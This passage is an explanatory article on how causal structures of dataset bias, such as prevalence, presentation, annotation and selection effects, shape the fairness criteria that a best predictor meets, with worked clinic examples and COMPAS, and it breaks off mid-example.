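# Causal structures of dataset bias and what each does to the fairness of a predictor

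## Causal graphs, group fairness and what makes a dataset biased

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people. These models learn from records of past cases to estimate, for example, the chance that a patient has a disease or that a borrower will repay a loan. The records have faults. A clinic's files cover only the patients who reached the clinic, diagnoses may be wrong more often for women than for men, and hospitals with different scanners produce different images of the same illness. A model trained on records like these can treat groups unequally even if nothing went wrong in its training.

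*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes pairs of medical-imaging datasets that no statistical test could tell apart, although their biases have different causes and need different remedies. To distinguish such cases, researchers draw what they believe caused what as a diagram of arrows, then work out the consequences from it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop this method.

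### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, with no loops. An arrow is a claim about what an intervention would do. For example, smoking → bladder cancer means that if people smoked less, fewer of them would develop the cancer, which a correlation alone cannot establish. Formally, each variable is a function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random noise, so leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that there is no direct effect.

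Jones and colleagues explain the rules using a graph of four variables. Arrows run from age and smoking to bladder cancer and from age to deafness, and no arrow joins age and smoking. Two variables in a graph can be statistically related only if a path connects them. A path is any sequence of arrows linking the two, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path makes them related depends on the variables along it and on which of those the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at people with a given value of it.

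In the path deafness ← age → bladder cancer, age is a common cause. Deaf people have more bladder cancer than others because they are older on average. Conditioning on age closes the path, so the relation disappears among people of the same age.

A chain behaves the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place, and within departments the gap disappeared. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, the graph is sex → department → admission, and conditioning on department closes the path.

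A collider is a node where two arrows on a path meet head to head, like bladder cancer in age → bladder cancer ← smoking. This path, by contrast, is closed by default, so age and smoking are unrelated in the population as a whole. Conditioning on the collider opens the path, so the two become related among people with bladder cancer. A young patient's cancer is probably not due to age, which makes smoking a more likely explanation. A statistician who studied only cancer patients would wrongly conclude that young people smoke more. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as being on a urology ward, also relates age and smoking, but more weakly.

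These observations add up to one rule, d-separation. Given the set of variables the analyst has conditioned on, a path is open when both of the following hold:

- no common cause or middle link of a chain on the path belongs to the set;
- every collider on the path belongs to the set, or has a descendant that does.

If no open path joins two variables, they are independent given the conditioning set. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a short guide on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, equates dependence with the existence of a connecting path, with the directions of the arrows as the only complication. Variables joined by an open path are nearly always dependent, but this is not guaranteed, because effects along two open paths can cancel exactly.

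The last part of the graph is the selection node S, which equals 1 for people in the dataset. Every analysis of the dataset conditions on S = 1, because it includes only those people. If chance alone decides who gets in, selection causes no bias and we can leave S out of the graph. If two variables both influence who gets in, S is a collider between them, and they will be related in the dataset even if they are unrelated in the world. This happens in the study of cancer patients, where people needed a cancer diagnosis to be included.

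All of this depends on the graph being correct. Graphs with different arrows can imply the same independences, so data alone often can't determine which one is right. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says the strength of causal graphs is that they make assumptions about a dataset explicit, and lists the difficulty of defining the graph as a common limitation.

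### The best predictor, and a baseline example

Fairness research mostly uses the same four variables. The sensitive attribute A records group membership, such as sex, race or age band. The true outcome Z is the outcome we want to predict. The label Y is the outcome recorded in the dataset, which equals Z when there is no label error. The inputs X are the data given to the model.

To study the data rather than the quality of somebody's training run, theorists ask what the best predictor would do. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, define two versions of it. The group-blind version returns the exact probability of the label given the inputs, and the group-aware version also takes the group into account:

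f(X) = P(Y = 1 | X)

f_A(X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

The group-blind value is an average of the group-aware values, weighted by how likely each group is given the inputs. The two versions agree whenever the group adds no information about the label beyond what the inputs provide. In both versions, the score contains all the information its inputs carry about Y. Both are also calibrated over the whole population, which means that among all the people who score 0.6, 60% have Y = 1. The group-blind version need not be calibrated within each group.

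In a small example, groups 0 and 1 each have 1,000 people, and everyone takes a screening test for a disease, with a result of low, middle or high. The two groups are exactly alike.

| Reading | People in each group | True risk | Have the disease | Do not | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 450 | no |
| Middle | 300 | 0.6 | 180 | 120 | yes |
| High | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 20 | yes |
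| All | 1,000 | 0.41 | 410 | 590 | 500 |

With no label error, the best predictor returns a risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. To turn these scores into decisions, the clinic flags anyone whose risk exceeds 0.5, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. In each group, this rule flags 500 people, including 360 of the 410 who are ill, a true positive rate of 0.878. The other 140 it flags are among the 590 who are well, a false positive rate of 0.237. Its precision is 360/500, or 0.72.

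The rule still misclassifies 190 people in every 1,000. Even the best predictor, which gives each person's exact risk, is sometimes wrong because someone with a risk of 0.6 has a 0.4 chance of not having the outcome.

### Three fairness criteria

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of the predictions to be equal across groups. Most criteria in use are versions of three independence conditions. In the notation used here, R is the score, Ŷ is the decision to flag, ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

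- Demographic parity is R ⊥ A. All groups then have the same distribution of scores, and at any threshold the same share of each group is flagged: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equal error rates is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which the literature calls equalised odds. Among people with the label the groups have the same true positive rate, and among people without it the same false positive rate. The stronger condition on scores, R ⊥ A | Y, goes by the name of separation and delivers equal error rates at every threshold.
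- Equal calibration is Y ⊥ A | R, or sufficiency. A given score means the same probability of the label in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) for every r.

Equal calibration can hold even when the scores are wrong, for example when a predictor overstates everyone's risk to the same extent. It does not guarantee equal precision, because precision also depends on how the flagged people's scores are distributed above the threshold. Equal precision is a separate condition, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ = 1, called predictive parity.

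The baseline passes all of these tests because the groups are alike in every respect that matters to the prediction. Both groups have 500 people flagged, the same error rates, the same risk at each score and the same precision. Most of the difficulty in fairness arises when groups differ in ways that matter to the prediction.

All the criteria except demographic parity compare predictions with Y, the recorded label, so a faulty label corrupts the fairness test as well as the model. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews and then checks its fairness against the same reviews. If managers mark some employees down unfairly, the model can reproduce the managers' prejudice and still pass the check.

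### The no-bias criterion

A photograph or scan carries information about both the outcome and the person. Jones and colleagues therefore split the input X into outcome-related inputs X_Z, which the true outcome causes, and group-revealing inputs X_A, which group membership causes. In a later paper, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that classifies skin lesions, with race as the sensitive attribute. The pixels that show the lesion would be X_Z and the pigmentation of the surrounding skin X_A. The model receives X whole, and the split is a way to reason about what it could pick up.

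A dataset is then unbiased if X_A is useless for predicting the label once one knows X_Z:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A, S = 1) = P(Y | X_Z, S = 1)

or, in shorter form, Y ⊥ X_A | {X_Z, S}. Jones and colleagues call this the no-bias criterion, and S appears in it because the only people available to learn from are those in the dataset. In the baseline example the test reading plays the part of X_Z. Suppose the file also contains something that gives the group away. A middle reading means a risk of 0.6 whoever it belongs to, so the extra information is dead weight and the criterion holds.

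d-separation shows what it takes to break it. In the unbiased graph the arrows are Z → X_Z, Z → Y and A → X_A, and there are no others. No path at all leads from X_A to Y.

X_A's only neighbour is A, so any path from X_A to Y must go through A. The arrow runs from A to X_A, so A cannot be a collider on such a path, and the path stays open at A as long as A itself is not an input to the predictor. From A, the path can continue to the true outcome, the outcome-related inputs or the label, and each route gives one of the three disparities.

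In a prevalence disparity, the outcome is more common in one group, so P(Z | A = 0) ≠ P(Z | A = 1), and the path is X_A ← A → Z → Y. Conditioning on X_Z does not close this path, because X_Z is only an effect of Z and leaves some uncertainty about it. If a test reading revealed the disease with certainty, group membership would add no information. With risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the disease remains uncertain, so the same middle reading indicates a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common. *No Fair Lunch* uses the example of Alzheimer's disease, where age is a known risk factor and a brain scan shows roughly how old the patient is.

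In a presentation disparity, A affects X_Z, so the same outcome produces different inputs in different groups, P(X_Z | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, A = 1). This creates the path X_A ← A → X_Z ← Z → Y, on which X_Z is a collider. If the disease is equally common in both groups, X_A on its own does not predict Y. The path opens only when the predictor conditions on X_Z, which it must do to be useful. For example, breast cancer looks different in men and women because of differences in tissue density, so a model can classify the image more accurately if it can also infer the patient's sex.

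In an annotation disparity, the group A affects the label Y directly. The same true outcome Z gets a different label depending on the group, P(Y | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(Y | Z, A = 1), and the path X_A ← A → Y is open even given Z. Jones and colleagues imagine chest X-rays labelled by a language model that processes the radiologists' reports and handles English better than Spanish. Traces of a particular hospital's scanner then help to predict the recorded label but not who is ill. In the other two disparities, X_A carries real information about the true outcome, at least for people like those in the dataset.

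A predictor that does receive A gains no information from X_A in any of these graphs, because conditioning on A closes every path at its first step. The bias remains but now enters through A.

### The same three disparities through selection

Selection can open equivalent paths even without an arrow from A to the rest of the graph, because S is a collider and any analysis of the selected data conditions on it.

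Selection causes prevalence bias when entry into the dataset depends on both the group and the true outcome. This opens the path X_A ← A → S ← Z → Y, and the disease will look more common in one group even if it is equally common in both. *No Fair Lunch* describes a skin-lesion dataset that includes only patients who had access to a dermatology clinic, and access differs by race. Selection causes annotation bias when entry depends on the group and the recorded label, which opens X_A ← A → S ← Y. If there is no label error, this is the same as selection on the true outcome.

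Selection on the group and on X_Z leaves the no-bias criterion for presentation intact. The path it creates, X_A ← A → S ← X_Z ← Z → Y, runs through X_Z as a link in a chain, so conditioning on X_Z closes it. In the example, a clinic that lost half of its low-reading patients from group 1 would still find a risk of 0.6 at every middle reading. Selection breaks the criterion when it depends on the group and on some unrecorded cause of the reading, such as how far a disease has progressed by the time of the scan. Jones and colleagues illustrate unequal presentation with two districts, one that refers patients for ultrasound early and another that refers them late, so that the same condition looks different in each.

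These are the simplest graphs that break the criterion. In the 2024 paper, Jones and colleagues add two more. In one, some feature of the image depends on both group and outcome, so a model that uses it conditions on a collider. In the other, the inputs cause the label, and annotators treat the same inputs differently by group. An unobserved common cause of X_A and X_Z would act much like a presentation disparity. Real datasets can contain several of these paths at once, some of them legitimate sources of information and some not.

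Some researchers object to drawing a causal arrow from race or sex. An older objection, reviewed in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), is that nobody can manipulate either one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that things like the choice of department are part of what sex is as a social status, and so cannot be effects of some separate trait. Pfohl and colleagues draw a two-headed arrow between A and the other variable instead of treating A as a direct cause. The two-headed arrow stands for an unobserved common cause that varies across groups. The three paths above remain if a two-headed arrow replaces the one from A to Z, X_Z or Y. This answers the objection about manipulation better than it answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because the graph still separates the group from its traits. The dispute continues in *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), where Leavitt argues that an effect of race need not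 hold all else equal, and that a contrast in which neighbourhood or criminal record varies along with race is also a well-defined causal effect.

### Faults of the data and faults of the model

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) defines dataset bias as bias in the data that even a "perfect" model would reflect, meaning a model with no error on the biased training set or on new data drawn the same way. Algorithmic bias is the bias that an imperfect model adds.

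The baseline data satisfy the no-bias criterion. Suppose, though, that a developer trains on very few people from group 1, and the model estimates 0.4 for middle readings in that group, where the true value is 0.6. The clinic would then flag only the high readings in group 1. It would catch 180 of the 410 people who are ill, and the group's true positive rate would fall from 0.878 to 0.439 while group 0's rate stayed the same. More data of the same kind would correct this serious inequality. If the data failed the no-bias criterion, more data of the same kind would only make the model's estimates of the biased distribution more precise.

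Ordinary training minimises average error on the training data (empirical risk minimisation). With plentiful data and a flexible enough model, it approaches the best predictor, which is why the best predictor is worth studying. The best predictor is still an idealisation, and a model trained on too little data can rely on X_A even where X_A is useless.

A dataset can also satisfy the no-bias criterion and still produce unequal flagging or unequal error rates. Suppose the reading causes the outcome rather than the reverse, as a high blood pressure reading might be said to cause a stroke, and high readings are more common in one group. The path from X_A to Y is X_A ← A → X_Z → Y. X_Z is the middle link of a chain, so conditioning on it closes the path and the criterion holds. A predictor will still flag that group at a higher rate, because "unbiased" here means only that the group-revealing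 inputs are redundant given X_Z.

### What other authors call these things

Pfohl and colleagues describe nearly the same structures using terms from the study of distribution shift, though here the shift is between groups rather than between training and deployment. They do not separate the true outcome from the recorded label, and they distinguish graphs in which the outcome causes the inputs from graphs in which the inputs cause the outcome.

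| What differs between groups | Name in Jones and colleagues | Name in Pfohl and colleagues | No-bias criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the outcome is; the outcome causes the inputs | prevalence disparity | label shift | fails |
| What inputs the same outcome produces | presentation disparity | presentation shift | fails |
| What label the same true outcome gets | annotation disparity | none; outcome shift is nearest | fails |
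| How likely the outcome is at the same inputs; the inputs cause the outcome | none | outcome shift | fails |
| How common each input value is; the inputs cause the outcome | none | covariate shift | holds |

Label shift means that the outcome is more frequent in one group, and the labels may all be correct. Outcome shift resembles an annotation disparity in the data, because in both cases people with identical inputs have different labels depending on their group. But an outcome shift may reflect a real difference, such as an unmeasured exposure that raises one group's risk, whereas an annotation disparity comes from how the labels were recorded.

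Papers use "measurement bias" for almost any fault in a dataset. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) it refers only to faulty inputs, and faulty labels are called label bias. Its example is using "days worked in the past three years" as a stand-in for job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) extends the term to labels as well, so it also covers using arrests as a stand-in for crimes. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) uses "measurement error" for a label that depends on whether the police reported a crime. Fawkes and colleagues use "measurement biases" most broadly, for faulty labels, selection, and the effect of a firm's own policies on the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default.

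It is safer to use "measurement bias" only for errors in the inputs, because errors in the inputs and errors in the labels differ in how far an analyst can correct them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) divides measurement error into label bias and feature bias and treats unrepresentative samples as a separate problem. It calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", with no general solution, but describes feature bias as statistically straightforward to handle if the labels are sound. Readers who meet "measurement bias" in a paper therefore have to check which variable is mismeasured before adopting any conclusion about how to correct it.

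The faults also tend to occur together. Fawkes and colleagues looked for their three biases in 14 standard benchmark datasets from fields such as credit, criminal justice and hiring. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

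## Real group differences in accurate and representative data

Suppose everyone in both groups takes the clinic's test, every reading is exact and every diagnosis is correct. The groups differ only in how common each reading is, and a given reading corresponds to the same risk in both. This happens most simply when the reading measures a cause of the disease, as in the earlier stroke example. Group 0 still has 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high readings, and group 1 has lower readings on the whole.

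| Reading | People in group 1 | True risk | Have the disease | Do not | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 0.1 | 70 | 630 | no |
| Middle | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 80 | yes |
| High | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | yes |
| All | 1,000 | 0.28 | 280 | 720 | 300 |

The best predictor returns the same three scores as before, and the clinic still flags anyone above 0.5. It now flags 300 people in group 1 and 500 in group 0, so demographic parity fails. The error rates also differ between the groups. The true positive rate is 210/280, or 0.75, in group 1 and 0.878 in group 0. The false positive rate is 90/720, or 0.125, in group 1 and 0.237 in group 0.

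The gaps come from the groups' different mixes of readings, since each person's score is the exact risk of people with that reading and the clinic applies one threshold to everybody. The rule misses ill people with low readings, who make up 70 of the 280 ill people in group 1 but only 50 of the 410 in group 0. Precision is also slightly lower in group 1, at 0.70 against 0.72 in group 0, because people with high readings make up a third of those flagged in group 1 and two fifths in group 0.

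Neither group is clearly worse off. Ill people are more likely to go undetected in group 1, healthy people are more likely to get a false alarm in group 0, and the rule makes fewer mistakes overall in group 1 (160 per 1,000 people, against 190 in group 0).

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, which Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Whether decisions hold everyone to the same standard depends on how they treat people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging minor drug offences, mostly in Black communities. Courts release the new defendants before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The policy arguably hurts those communities,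 but the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, because more defendants would not reoffend and the number wrongly detained has not changed.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both claims true of the data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The clinic has the same pattern, with a false positive rate almost twice as high in group 0 and nearly equal precision. A gap in error rates is therefore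 not enough to show that a predictor is unfair. COMPAS could still be unfair, because the county recorded arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

The clinic is one case of a more general analysis. Pfohl and colleagues assumed representative data and correct labels, drew a causal graph for each of four simple group differences, and worked out which criteria the best predictor meets. In the table, "no" means that the graph does not guarantee that the criterion holds, though it still could by coincidence.

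| Difference between groups | Equal calibration, group-blind | Equal calibration, group-aware | Equal error rates, group-blind | Equal error rates, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | yes | yes | no | no |
| Outcome shift | no | yes | no | no |
| Label shift | no | yes | yes | no |
| Presentation shift | no | yes | no | no |

The group-aware predictor has equal calibration whatever the causal graph, because its score is the exact probability of the outcome for people with the same group and inputs. In each group, 60% of the people who score 0.6 have the outcome.

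**Covariate shift.** The inputs cause the outcome, and some inputs are more common in one group, as in the clinic. The graph is A ↔ X → Y. X is not a collider on this path, so conditioning on it closes the path and gives Y ⊥ A | X. Once we know the inputs, the group tells us nothing more, and the two versions of the best predictor coincide:

P(Y = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X) = R

Everyone who scores r has a risk of r given their inputs, whichever group they are in. The share of them with the outcome is therefore r in both groups, so the predictor is equally calibrated. This doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because the arrow between A and X still links them when we condition on Y. For example, ill people in group 1 still have lower readings than ill people in group 0.

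**Outcome shift.** The inputs again cause the outcome and are equally common in both groups, but the same inputs carry a different risk in each group. The graph is X → Y ↔ A. A group-blind predictor has to average the two risks, so it overstates the risk in one group and understates it in the other. It still satisfies demographic parity, because both groups have the same distribution of inputs and so the same distribution of scores. Y is a collider, so the inputs are associated with the group among people with the outcome, and error rates can differ between groups even for a group-aware predictor.

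COMPAS scores overstate women's risk relative to men's. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County data plotted by Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. A court that applied one threshold to both sexes would detain some women while releasing higher-risk men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016 because it makes the estimates more accurate.

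**Label shift.** The outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease produces a shadow on a scan, and the outcome is more common in one group. The graph is A ↔ Y → X. The only path from A to X runs through Y, and conditioning on Y closes it, so X ⊥ A | Y. A group-blind score is a function of X alone, so it inherits this independence. For any threshold t,

P(f(X) > t | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(f(X) > t | Y = 1, A = 1)

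and the same holds for people with Y = 0. These are equal error rates. The derivation doesn't use the fact that f is the best predictor, so a bad group-blind model would have equal error rates as well.

In a variant of the clinic example, the disease causes the reading and group 0 is unchanged. Group 1 has as many healthy people at each reading as group 0, 590 in total, but half as many ill people at each reading, so 205 of its 795 members are ill. Among people with a middle reading, the risk is 0.6 in group 0 and 90/210, or 0.429, in group 1. A group-blind predictor gives all of them the average risk, 270/510, or 0.529. It flags them all and has a true positive rate of 0.878 and a false positive rate of 0.237 in both groups, but its score of 0.529 is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1.

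A group-aware predictor gets the risks right, so it stops flagging middle readings in group 1 and makes 135 mistakes there instead of 165. The group's true positive rate drops from 0.878 to 0.439, and its false positive rate falls to 0.034. An auditor who looked only at true positive rates would think the more accurate predictor was the unfair one.

**Presentation shift.** The outcome is equally common in both groups but produces different inputs in each. The graph is A ↔ X ← Y. Because X is a collider, the same input can correspond to a different risk in each group, as in a presentation disparity, so the group-blind predictor isn't equally calibrated across groups. Conditioning on Y doesn't separate X from A, because an arrow joins them directly, so the predictor isn't guaranteed to have equal error rates, whether or not it uses group membership.

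These graphs affect how to interpret audits. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) treats sensitivity, another name for the true positive rate, as "prevalence-independent". Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the patient subgroups its method discovered, and the paper concludes that differences in prevalence were not enough to explain the disparities. If the disease produces the same inputs in every subgroup and the model is group-blind, sensitivity is independent of prevalence, so a gap that wide rules out a pure label shift. The gap does not show that the model is at fault, though, because under covariate shift even the best possible predictor has a sensitivity of 0.878 in one group and 0.75 in the other. The difference in readings that causes this also causes the difference in prevalence.

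### Why no case guarantees equal performance

Accuracy, precision and error rates depend only on each person's score and label, so they are equal across groups if the groups have the same joint distribution of scores and labels, {R, Y} ⊥ A. None of the four graphs implies this independence, even for the best predictor. Each has an arrow between A and either X or Y, so the groups differ in their inputs, their outcomes or both, and the scores depend on the inputs.

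One measure can still be equal across groups. If the clinic in the first table flagged only high readings, precision would be 0.9 in both groups, but the true positive rates would be 0.439 and 0.321. An auditor could therefore report the model as fair by choosing precision or unfair by choosing the true positive rate.

Sometimes a single variable accounts for the differences between groups. Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs get equally good predictions in both groups. Under label shift, the same is true of people with the same outcome, provided the model is group-blind. Pfohl and colleagues use this as the basis for a controlled evaluation method that compares groups after matching them on a chosen variable.

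### The simulation

The theory concerns perfect predictors, so Pfohl and colleagues checked it on models trained in the ordinary way. They generated artificial data for seven settings: the four simple shifts, two combinations of them, and one in which the group can almost be determined from the input. Each setting had 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases. Each case had one numerical input, a yes-or-no outcome and membership in one of two groups.

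In the covariate shift setting, the input averaged −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and the same formula converted it to a risk in both groups. In the outcome shift setting, a higher input raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. In the label shift setting, the outcome occurred in 50% of one group and 10% of the other. The researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, in three ways: on the input alone, on the input plus the group, and separately for each group.

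Including group membership as an input generally improved the models' probability estimates, both overall and within groups. The exceptions were the covariate shift setting, where in theory the group adds no information, and the setting where the other inputs already reveal the group. The group-blind models were miscalibrated within groups wherever the group carried extra information, while the group-aware models were calibrated in every setting. Even with better estimates, sensitivity often rose while specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag) fell, or the reverse.

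The researchers generated the data from the graphs, so these results show that ordinary models with plenty of data behave much as the theory predicts, but not which graph a real dataset follows. The same paper also reports two tests on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, whose graph is unknown. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but did little to improve predictions of who earned more than $50,000. In both tasks, group-blind models were only slightly miscalibrated.

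### What ordinary training favours

Seven years earlier, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, had shown that ordinary training tends towards equal calibration without anyone asking for it. Their theorem bounds a model's calibration gap, which is the average distance between a person's score and the true frequency of the outcome among people in the same group with the same score. If the model minimises squared error,

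calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess error)

where the excess error is how much larger the model's average squared error is than that of the best group-aware predictor. As the error approaches the minimum, the gap must approach zero.

The square root makes this guarantee weak unless the excess error is very small. An excess error of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.4, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful, while 0.0001 allows 0.04. The excess has three sources: too little data, a model too simple to represent the best predictor, and inputs that don't reveal the group. More data and a more flexible model reduce only the first two, so a group-blind model can stay miscalibrated however long it is trained, as in the label-shift clinic.

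The result for error rates is the opposite. Liu and colleagues measured how far each group's average score lies from the overall average among people with the same label. For the best group-aware predictor, this gap is at least the average distance between a group's prevalence and the overall prevalence, multiplied by the share of the variation in the outcome that the inputs and the group leave unexplained. In the covariate-shift clinic this product is 0.065 × 0.564, or 0.037, and the actual gap is exactly equal to it. Ill people score 0.67 on average in group 0 and 0.57 in group 1, and more training data will not remove this difference.

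The criteria can also conflict with one another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated within each group and give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both. Chouldechova showed that at any threshold the false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × the true positive rate, where p is the prevalence. Groups with different prevalence and equal but imperfect precision therefore cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates.

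Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The models were close to calibrated by sex and race, even without group membership as an input. Extra training data shrank the calibration gap but not the gap in scores between groups among people with the same label. The later simulation by Pfohl and colleagues suggests that the calibration of the group-blind models depended partly on the dataset, since the group-blind models in the simulation were visibly miscalibrated wherever group membership mattered.

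### Accurate records of an unjust world

A real difference between groups can result from injustice. Group 0 may be sicker, for example, because its members long lived beside polluting factories. Data that record its illness accurately then also reflect that injustice, and a predictor that reproduces the difference may help to prolong the injustice.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, objectionable social structures that accurate data record. Even a perfect measure of crime would reflect how a society defines crime. They add that societal bias may have no technical solution. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* uses the term "historical bias" and gives the example of image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500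 companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women than that.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that past injustice sometimes makes data inaccurate, in which case more accurate data help. In other cases, she argues, it produces real differences in health, skills or wealth, and even decisions based on accurate data compound the original wrong. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes an older example, in which insurers used past mortality figures to treat early death as the statistical fate of African Americans. People could object to this on grounds of equality even if the figures were right.

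Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination, but reply that estimates of present risk can still be correct, and that it would be misleading to call an algorithm or its data unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. They add that policymakers may try to reduce the differences and may debate how. The reply is persuasive about the estimates, but Hellman's complaint is about decisions, and an accurate estimate doesn't settle what to do with it. A clinic that offers follow-up tests to people with high risk scores directs care to the group with more disease, whereas an insurer that charged high scorers more would make that group pay for its misfortune.

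The data also cannot show whether a difference counts as historical bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive attribute that "in principle" should not exist, so whether it is present depends on a prior view of how the world ought to be.

Pfohl and colleagues concede much of this. Their analysis assumes that predicting as accurately as possible for every group serves the fairness goal, but they warn readers not to take that for granted. They regard fairness as a matter of how a policy affects people, not an inherent property of the model. They also accept that accurate models can cause harm, citing *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). For example, if a hospital withholds treatment from patients with a poor forecast, their deaths will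 confirm the forecast. Liu and colleagues similarly concede that calibration is an appropriate standard only where we expect ordinary machine learning to be fair.

Ordinary people also seem to care where a difference came from. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models for two racial groups. When participants had no information about group differences, or the groups were equally easy to predict, they preferred models with equal accuracy. When separate models for each group had done better on one group, they often rated a joint model that kept the difference as fairer. They were less tolerant if the gap seemed to come from unbalanced data collection. The researchers recruited mainly through a university engineering department, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn,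 so the participants probably knew more about machine learning than most people such models affect.

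## How selection into the dataset changes the predictor

So far, the clinic's data have covered everyone in both groups. Real datasets leave people out, because a hospital has files only on its patients and a bank knows the repayment history only of people it lent to. If the labels are still correct but some people are missing, the harm to the predictor depends on why they are missing, and one formula gives the size of the harm.

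### The odds formula

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. A model learns the risk among people with S = 1, which Bayes' rule relates to the true risk:

P(Y = 1 | x, a, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x, a) / P(S = 1 | x, a)

The same equation holds with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing one by the other cancels P(S = 1 | x, a) and leaves

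odds in the dataset = true odds × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x, a) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, x, a)

where both odds refer to people in group a with inputs x. The fraction at the end, the selection ratio, compares how likely people with the outcome and people without it are to enter the dataset, given the same group and inputs. A ratio of 1 leaves the risk correct, and a ratio of 0.5 halves the odds.

The formula does not include the number of records, so collecting more in the same way changes nothing. Jones and colleagues suggest that a prevalence disparity caused by unequal access to care may disappear with infinite data or with targeted collection. The formula supports their suggestion about targeted collection, but infinite data would help only if the inputs fully determined the outcome, since no ratio can change a risk of 0 or 1.

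If only the inputs and the group influence who gets into the dataset, the ratio is 1 for everyone, and the best group-aware predictor is correct no matter how unbalanced the dataset is. This holds only for combinations of inputs and group that appear in the data. If the clinic's file contained nobody from group 1 with a low reading, the model would have to extrapolate their risk from other patients.

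A group-blind predictor has less protection against selection, because it averages the groups' risks in whatever proportions the dataset contains. In the label-shift clinic of the previous section, patients with a middle reading had a risk of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.429 in group 1, and the group-blind score was 0.529. Removing a random half of group 1 from the dataset would raise that score to 0.556 without changing either group's risk.

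If selection depends only on the outcome, the ratio is the same for everyone. Suppose the dataset from the baseline clinic, where the groups are exactly alike, is missing a random half of the ill patients in each group. The odds halve, and risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.053, 0.429 and 0.818. Patients with a middle reading now score below the 0.5 threshold, so the true positive rate falls from 0.878 to 0.439 in both groups. The scores still rank people correctly, and lowering the threshold to one third would restore the original decisions.

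### Half of one group's ill patients missing

Now suppose that only group 1 lost half of its ill patients, perhaps because they could not get an appointment. Group 0's records are complete. In group 1 the file contains:

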